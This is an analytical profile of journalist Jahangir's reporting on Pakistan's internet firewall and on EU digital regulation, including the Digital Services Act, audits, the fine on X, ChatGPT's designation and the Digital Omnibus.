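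Jahangir wrote about the slowdown for Dawn on 22 August. In the excerpt quoted in Internet Society's *What's Happening With the Internet in Pakistan?* (2024), she accuses the government of "obfuscation" and calls on the authorities to tell the truth. Her industry sources hinted that the PTA was installing equipment at the gateways of the two largest content delivery networks, which store copies of online material close to users. That month, RFE/RL's *Pakistan's Internet 'Firewall' Aimed At Crushing Dissent Upends Livelihoods* quoted her, as a GNI representative, on the privacy risks of stricter controls. Her Dawn article is therefore better read as informed commentary than as detached reporting.

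A week later, a minister told parliament that the PTA was using the system to block apps and websites (Freedom Network, *Digital Pakistan Monitor*, 2024). In November, a senior official at a leading internet provider told Al Jazeera that tests of the firewall had caused the July disruptions (*Pakistan tests secret China-like ‘firewall’ to tighten online surveillance*, 2024). He said the new technology was Chinese and gave finer control over individual apps and websites.

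On 9 September 2025, Amnesty International (2025) published a year-long investigation conducted with several news organisations and research groups. Using trade records, it found that Sandvine had shipped equipment to Inbox and two other Pakistani companies, SN Skies and A Hamson, with the first records dating from 2017. It concluded that the first version of the Web Monitoring System used Sandvine's technology. These findings support the main claims of the 2019 story with trade records that Jahangir and Ali did not have. *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International's slides from that November, credits Coda Story with breaking the news.

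Amnesty dates the first installation to 2018, which is probably too early. The parties only signed in December of that year, and an Inbox employee said the system was not running in October 2019.

It also found, from leaked documents, that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, had supplied a replacement in 2023. Amnesty believes this is a commercial version of China's "Great Firewall" censorship system. Thales of France provided licensing software, and Niagara Networks of the United States provided hardware. Niagara told Amnesty that it often does not know who ends up with its products, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. A German company, Utimaco, and an Emirati one, Datafusion, supplied most of the technology for the separate phone interception system.

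The newer system is also more powerful. According to the slides, the PTA can use it to block VPNs, see which phone and SIM card visited a website, read unencrypted emails, and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. The slides do not identify anyone whom the PTA infected this way. The first version was supposed to search the internet for "immoral" content by keyword. It blocked websites, but the technology was not good enough for the keyword search. In 2019 Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy told Coda Story that the state would be able to monitor citizens' online activity almost constantly, which describes the later system better than the one in the contract.

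The PTA chairman's claim that this was only an upgrade is partly right, because early versions of the Chinese system reused equipment from Sandvine and Niagara. But the core technology came from a new supplier, and the PTA issued no public tender for it.

Pakistan's government did not answer Amnesty's letters. Rumours circulated that it would switch off the firewall before an auction of 5G frequencies, but a parliamentary committee heard in February 2026 that they were wrong. Freedom Network's *Digital Pakistan Monitor* (2026) notes that the system remains in place and officials still prefer to call it the "Web Management System".

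## What has Jahangir written and edited on technology and AI policy since 2024?

Since 2024 Jahangir has written mostly about European regulation, especially the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The law also matters outside Europe because other governments often borrow from European digital laws, and platforms may change how they moderate content worldwide to comply with them. People in the field call this the "Brussels effect".

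### Trusted flaggers

The DSA came into full effect on 17 February 2024. Six days later, Jahangir (2024) explained one of its less familiar parts in *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act’s Trusted Flaggers*. A trusted flagger is an organisation with expertise in some kind of illegal content, such as child abuse images or fake products, and platforms must deal with its reports first. Platforms used to choose these partners themselves. Under the DSA, a regulator in each EU country, called the Digital Services Coordinator, decides who qualifies. Applicants must show expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms. Once approved, they must publish a yearly report on what they flagged, and the regulator can revoke their status.

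Jahangir's main concern was that governments could use this system to get lawful posts removed, since police forces and other public bodies can apply. Jacob van de Kerkhof, a researcher at Utrecht University, told her that flaggers had mostly reported breaches of platforms' own rules, while the DSA covers only illegal content. He thought a regulator's backing for these reports could affect free expression. For example, Facebook had removed drill rap videos after London's Metropolitan Police referred them, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal. Israel's Supreme Court, however, had ruled that a state cyber unit could lawfully use such a channel.

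Jahangir also pointed out that platforms must report how many requests came from trusted flaggers, but the reporting templates do not let them separately count requests from flaggers with government ties.

Trusted flaggers can't order a platform to remove anything. They only notify platforms of content they consider illegal, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. This limits the danger, though a cautious company may still find it easier to delete a post than to dispute the notice.

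That May, *More Questions Than Flags* (Jahangir, Vialle and Moses, 2024) examined the system from the point of view of small civil society groups. Many of these groups help journalists and activists who face threats online, and were used to contacting platforms through WhatsApp or Signal. Now platforms wanted emails, and some countries recommended a dashboard. Applicants also needed a record of successful reports, which is hard to build without good access to the platforms. A public register of flaggers could expose vulnerable groups, such as helplines for gay and transgender people, to their opponents. Platforms might also prioritize European flaggers over groups elsewhere.

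Most of this was prediction, since only Finland had appointed a flagger by then. It drew on conversations with civil society groups and included no figures. But the Commission eventually accepted that the system needed more guidance. It published draft guidelines on 29 May 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. It planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year, according to Digital Watch's *EU launches consultation on trusted flagger guidelines under the DSA*.

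### Who sets the test in a DSA audit?

Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must also pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they comply with the DSA. Pielemeier, Jahangir and Ross (2024) wrote about these audits in *Ensuring Digital Services Act Audits Deliver on Their Promise* while all three worked at GNI.

Their most important criticism was that the Commission had set no standards, so "companies get to provide the answer key". Each company chooses its own benchmarks, and each auditor works out its own method. For example, platforms have to assess the "systemic risks" they create, but experts disagree about what a systemic risk is, so a platform could choose an undemanding definition and pass.

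They also thought the Commission was asking auditors for too much certainty. It wanted "reasonable assurance", meaning the auditor states that the information is correct in all important respects. With "limited assurance", the auditor says only that it found no sign of a serious error. The authors called the higher standard "effectively impossible" to apply without agreed definitions. They added that few firms had the right mix of technical and human rights expertise, and that the independence rules excluded some of these firms because of related work they had already done for the platforms.

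GNI had an interest in this because some of its members faced the audits, which a lower level of assurance would have made easier for them. The remedy the authors favoured, shared principles with trained and accredited assessors, also closely resembles GNI's own system.

But the criticism of the benchmarks has held up well. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports, which were published at the end of 2024 and written mainly by the Big Four accounting firms. He found them "not very ambitious". Platforms had defined their own benchmarks, and auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law. But he proposed that auditors do more, whereas GNI had suggested asking less of them at first.

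Jahangir returned to the subject when she hosted the Tech Policy Press podcast *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports* (2025). Her guests were her former co-author Hilary Ross, Magdalena Jozwiak of the DSA Observatory and Svea Windwehr of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Pecher and Srba (2026) still thought little was known about how well the audits ensure compliance.

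### Can regulators align their rules?

In June 2024, Jahangir (2024) described three attempts to make social media rules more consistent across borders in *From Local Laws to Global Standards*. The European Commission had signed agreements with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the British regulator Ofcom and a group of European media regulators. The parties would share research and the findings of companies' risk assessments, but not confidential information. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had brought 87 networks of regulators together in Dubrovnik, where Jahangir took part in a panel. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network wanted its members to assess risk in similar ways.

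Regulators have practical reasons to cooperate. If someone in one country harasses a person in another, on a platform based in a third, no single regulator can easily deal with the case. But Jahangir expected joint enforcement to be difficult. She saw a large gap in money, staff and skills between regulators in rich countries and those in the Global Majority, and many of the officials in Dubrovnik had spent their careers regulating broadcasters and were still learning about the internet.

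The article relies on official statements and Jahangir's observations at the conference, and it doesn't measure the gap. She also says little about whether common standards could help governments that want to censor. She mentions that civil society groups had concerns about UNESCO's guidelines but doesn't say what they were. This is a significant omission because some Pakistani officials were defending their own controls as part of a global trend.

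### The fine on X

After she became an editor, Jahangir followed the European Commission's case against Elon Musk's X. In April 2025 she wrote an explainer on it, which the Press Council of South Africa republished as *Understanding the EU’s Digital Services Act enforcement against X*. The Commission had opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 under the act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Joris van Hoboken of the University of Amsterdam told her that the whole framework would be in question if X got away with its strategy of attacking the law's legitimacy.

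On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Jahangir (2025), in *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*, reported three violations:

- X misled users with its blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy.
- It did not keep a working public database of its advertisements.
- It prevented researchers from getting access to public data.

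The company had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to submit a plan for the other two. TikTok had avoided a fine over its own advertising database by promising changes. The decision came nearly two years after the proceedings began, not "nearly a year" as Jahangir says.

American officials saw the case as an attack on American companies and free speech. Vice President JD Vance accused the EU of going after American companies "over garbage". The free speech objection is weak in this case because none of the three violations involves refusing to remove a post. It is stronger against the Commission's other investigations of X, which cover illegal content and the algorithms that promote posts. Jahangir reports the American criticism but quotes nobody defending X's conduct on the three points.

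She also asked why the fine came when it did. Mathias Vermeulen of AWO, a law firm and consultancy, thought the cause was pressure within Europe rather than American politics. The evidence in her article fits his view. Emmanuel Macron had complained about slow enforcement, and an EU court had just rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation under the DSA. Only six of 14 formal proceedings had reached even preliminary findings.

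Jahangir has criticised weak enforcement herself. In November 2025 she reported on the European Democracy Shield, a plan to counter disinformation and foreign interference. According to the summary she shared on Bluesky, the Commission launched it with "much fanfare but limited firepower" because it relied on coordination and voluntary measures.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

One of Jahangir's most substantial articles on AI is about how this law applies to chatbots. In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, Jahangir (2025) asked what would happen if the Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million.

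The DSA was written for services that carry, store or find other people's material, but ChatGPT writes its own answers. Joan Barata, a visiting professor at Católica University in Porto, argued that only some of ChatGPT's features count as search. He also expected confusion between the DSA and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

Other experts focused on the consequences. Laureline Lemoine of AWO said OpenAI would have to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, children and mental health every year and whenever it launched a feature likely to have a critical impact. She thought this might delay new features in Europe. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam noted that the DSA, unlike the AI Act, gives researchers a right to data. She said this right might extend to training data or to a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

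Jahangir concluded that the decision could shape the rules for all large generative AI systems in Europe. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, calling it a "hybrid service", and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The designation settles the classification for now but leaves open Barata's question about how to apply search engine rules to the rest of a chatbot.

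Vermeulen told Jahangir that the DSA would be a "tough reality check" for an industry used to voluntary safety frameworks and benchmarks it defines itself. That is true of the legal duties, but less so of the benchmarks. ChatGPT will now need annual audits too, and Jahangir pointed out in 2024 that the companies set the benchmarks for those audits.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 Jahangir reported on leaked drafts of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws. It would affect the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law. In *EU Set the Global Standard on Privacy and AI* (2025), she described these changes, among others:

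| Subject | Existing rule | Leaked draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | Includes many advertising IDs and cookies | Might exclude data that cannot directly identify someone |
| Requests to see or delete one's data | People can use them in disputes or investigations | Only for "data protection purposes" |
| Health, politics and sexual orientation | Protected even if a company infers them | Protected only if the person disclosed them |
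| Training AI on personal data | No special exception | Allowed as a "legitimate interest", with safeguards |
| High-risk AI systems | Main duties due in 2026 | One-year grace period for some companies |
| AI systems whose makers declare them exempt from the high-risk rules | Makers must register them in an EU database | No registration |

The last change could make mistakes much harder to find. Companies already decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but the register lets outsiders see that they have claimed it. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called the existing reporting duties "the bare minimum".

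For the GDPR changes, Jahangir relied mainly on an analysis by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed many complaints against technology companies. For the AI Act, she drew on reports by other news organisations. Everyone she quotes by name opposes the plan, and she gives the Commission's case only briefly. She says the AI Act entered into force "earlier this year", but it did so in August 2024.

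The case for the Omnibus is that complicated rules hold back European companies, as former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi argued in a 2024 report on competitiveness. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act as an example of the burden. Lawfare reported that the Commission described its proposal, published on 19 November, as "simplification, not deregulation". But the proposal included an exemption for using sensitive data in AI systems, which goes beyond reducing paperwork.

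Jahangir had examined Draghi's argument that April in *What's Behind Europe's Push to "Simplify" Tech Regulation?* (2025), for which she interviewed six experts on digital regulation and competition. Most accepted that the rules were complex, particularly for small firms, but doubted that removing them would make Europe competitive. Alexandre de Streel of the University of Namur pointed out that Silicon Valley developed in California, one of the most regulated American states. He thought capital markets, attitudes to risk and the single market mattered more. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, supported simpler reporting for small businesses but said "simplification" had become a code word for deregulation.

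The California example shows that a region can have strict rules and a successful technology industry, but not that the rules have no drawbacks or that Europe's are well designed. Jahangir's conclusion was more moderate than some of her interviewees'. She blamed fragmented markets, a lack of strategy and limited risk capital, and warned that even good rules could become "dead letters" without coordination.

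She was blunter on Bluesky, where she wrote on 18 November that Europe was "chanting that deregulation will spark innovation" and had "nothing to show for it". This was premature, since the Commission had not yet published the Omnibus. The next day she called the proposal "a sweeping rollback of core digital rights", though she was introducing an article by Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now and may have been summarising his view.

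### Podcasts, series and fellowships

Jahangir also interviewed Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, about a possible delay to the AI Act in the Tech Policy Press episode *Addressing Questions Over Europe’s AI Act, Digital Sovereignty and More*. The episode's introduction mentions pressure from industry and the US government, and difficulty finishing the technical standards. The unfinished standards are probably the best argument for a delay, because companies need to know in detail what the law requires of them.

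After the Commission published the Omnibus, she interviewed Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute and Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, both of which study AI's effects on society. European leaders were promising "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. The notes to Tech Policy Press' *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (2025) include the question of what kind of sovereignty Europe would get if the Omnibus gave large technology firms more power.

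A month earlier, Jahangir (2025) had launched a series called "Ideas for Europe's Future" with *What Europe Needs to Lead the Fight for Democracy*. The series began the day after a Brussels conference on digital sovereignty, and its articles give the views of outside contributors.

Most of the publication's work on data centres is also by other people. Louis Boyd-Madsen wrote an investigation into how data centres had outpaced energy planning in Ireland, with the research group AlgorithmWatch. Jahangir promoted it as "our investigation" and called Ireland a warning for the EU, which plans to triple its data centre capacity. Tech Policy Press was also a partner in "Dark Side of the Boom", a series by 14 Asian news outlets on the environmental and social costs of AI. It is unclear how much of this work Jahangir edited.

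She also helps bring in new writers. In *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) introduced ten fellows chosen from more than 2,200 applicants. One of them, the Indian lawyer Apar Gupta, wrote the publication's critical article on India's AI summit, *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026).

The separate British fellowship with openDemocracy went to Jade Ruyu Yan, who joined that outlet's investigative team. The 12-month post, advertised as *Tech Reporting Fellow, Tech Policy Press*, required at least one analysis and one feature a month. Aman Sethi, openDemocracy's editor-in-chief, said small newsrooms struggle to investigate an industry so concentrated and so widespread. Jahangir told openDemocracy that British decisions on the growing concentration of power in technology send signals that "resonate globally".

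### Who makes the rules, and who lives with them?

Jahangir often returns to the idea that a few powerful governments and companies make decisions that affect people who had no part in them. In her report on the Omnibus, she noted that the GDPR had influenced privacy laws in Brazil, India and California, so weakening it could affect people outside Europe. She and her co-authors made a similar point about trusted flaggers, writing that large organisations can afford to take part but may not represent the people who most need help. In July 2025 she discussed how geopolitics affects technology policy, including in Global Majority countries, on *Changing Landscapes* (2025), a podcast from the Centre for Communication Governance at an Indian university.

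She has made this argument mainly about platforms and personal data, and has said less about how it applies to AI. Several experts in her April 2025 article agreed that Europe's overlapping laws are especially hard on small companies. Jahangir acknowledges the problem and favours better coordination, but she does not say which duties, if any, she would remove.

Her articles and interviews on AI cover privacy, transparency, corporate power and the enforcement of laws. They contain little about catastrophic risks or technical alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Her own views on these risks are unknown. Tech Policy Press has published other writers on AI safety, including Antonina Vikhrest, who argued in November 2025 that the field could learn from two decades of trust and safety work at online platforms.
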